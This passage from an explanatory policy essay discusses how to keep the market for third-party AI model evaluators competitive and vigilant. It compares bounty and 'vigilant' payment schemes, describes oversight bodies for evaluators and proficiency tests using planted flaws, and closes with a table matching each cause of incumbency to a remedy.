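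The order of reforms also matters. If grants and handover files produced ten new evaluators while developers remained free to choose the most lenient, scrutiny could weaken. Opening the market before changing who chooses the evaluator is especially risky if evaluators depend on developers' fees.

### Paying evaluators to be vigilant

An outside body that pays evaluators still has to decide what to reward. *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) models a market in which AI companies buy oversight from private regulators. It compares a "bounty", which pays a regulator only for catching unsafe behaviour, with a "vigilant" scheme, which pays the regulator unless it missed something it should have caught.

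The bounty can reward the regulator that does less to prevent harm, because companies adapt to the regulator they face. A company that faces a careful regulator behaves safely, so the regulator finds no violations and earns no bounty. A lax regulator gives the company more opportunity to behave unsafely, occasionally catches it, and collects the bounty.

In an invented example, careful work costs an evaluator 10 more than lax work. A developer behaves safely under a careful evaluator but cuts corners under a lax one, which catches it 40% of the time. If evaluators earn a bounty of 100 for catching a problem, the lax one earns 40 on average and the careful one, with nothing to catch, loses 10. If an evaluator is instead paid 100 unless someone later discovers a problem it missed, and half of missed problems are discovered, the careful one earns 90 after its extra cost. The lax one misses the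 problem 60% of the time and loses its payment in half of those cases, so it earns 70 on average.

The vigilant scheme works only if enough misses become known. In this example, being careful is no longer profitable if fewer than about one in six misses is discovered, because the lax evaluator then almost always keeps its money. Outsiders currently have little data with which to judge AI evaluators' verdicts, so a government that adopted this scheme now might pay every evaluator regardless of quality. Repeating a random sample of evaluations, as the colleges did in Gujarat, would reveal more misses.

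The scheme also carries a risk for newcomers. An honest evaluator can miss a flaw through bad luck, and losing a payment could ruin a group with one client but barely affect a group with ten. The paying body could instead judge whether the evaluator followed a reasonable method, which is fairer but requires someone to examine its work closely.

### Who checks the evaluators?

Brundage and colleagues want a nonprofit "auditor of auditors", modelled on the body that oversees US audit firms. Its standards would need government approval, and it could withdraw an evaluator's accreditation. Kalkar and colleagues would have their licensing body review evaluations that were especially important or had drawn credible complaints, along with some chosen at random. An evaluator whose conclusions lacked support would have to redo the analysis at its own expense. After serious or repeated failures, it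 would get no new work while the body reconsidered its licence.

Oversight keeps the market open only if the buyer uses the results. According to the European Commission, national regulators inspected 737 audits of listed companies, banks and similar bodies, mostly in 2021, and found an average of 2.6 deficiencies per audit. Yet only 17% of companies' audit committees used such inspection findings when they monitored their auditors. If a fund chose the AI evaluators, it could be required to use inspection findings. If developers still chose them, the overseer could publish the findings so that a poor record would at least be embarrassing.

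Regular tests of evaluators' skill might help newcomers even more, because a group can take one before it has had any clients. Kalkar and her colleagues point to forensic laboratories, where examiners take independent proficiency tests, and suggest including hidden test cases in evaluators' normal work where possible. For AI, someone could train known flaws into a model and see how many each evaluator found. A newcomer could cite a good result when competing with an incumbent that has years of experience.

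Such a test would need many planted flaws. An evaluator that finds 60% of flaws on average would find at least eight in a test with ten about 17% of the time, so a small test could easily rank a mediocre evaluator above a better one. Planted flaws may also be easier to find than those that arise by accident.

The overseer would need scarce specialists too. If it hired them from METR and Apollo Research, it would weaken the organisations it supervised and might share their blind spots. Gujarat avoided some of this problem by using engineering colleges that did not compete with the auditors they checked. Universities and government institutes could check AI evaluators in the same way, at least for the tests that are easiest to repeat.

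### Matching the measure to the cause

An incumbent may keep its place for several reasons, and each calls for a different measure.

| Why the incumbent stays | Measure that addresses it | Main cost or risk |
|---|---|---|
| The developer likes its findings | Outside assignment and payment from a pool | More frequent learning costs and a single powerful buyer |
| It knows the developer's systems | Handover file, or a newcomer working alongside it | Shared blind spots or duplicated work |
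| Rivals can't afford a first engagement | Start-up grants | Some groups will fail |
| Rivals lack security approval | One check that every developer accepts | One mistake affects every developer |
| Rivals have no track record | Tests with planted flaws | Good tests are expensive to build |
| Nobody notices its poor work | Repeating a sample of evaluations | Takes scarce specialists away from new evaluations |
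| Nobody else can do the work | Long-term grants for training and new methods | Results may take years |

Using the wrong measure could waste money or make matters worse. A developer that keeps an evaluator because it is lenient won't replace it just because the handover file is excellent. If rivals can't afford to start, an open competition will attract the same bidder every year.

The problem in the last row is the hardest to fix. METR and the UK AI Security Institute both test AI systems on long unsupervised tasks, but the institute sets its own priorities and can't be hired. A body that assigned this work at random might have few candidates besides METR. Before random assignment could work, a grant would have to help another group learn to run such tests. Developers could begin that training now by letting the group work alongside METR, without waiting for a fund or a new law.
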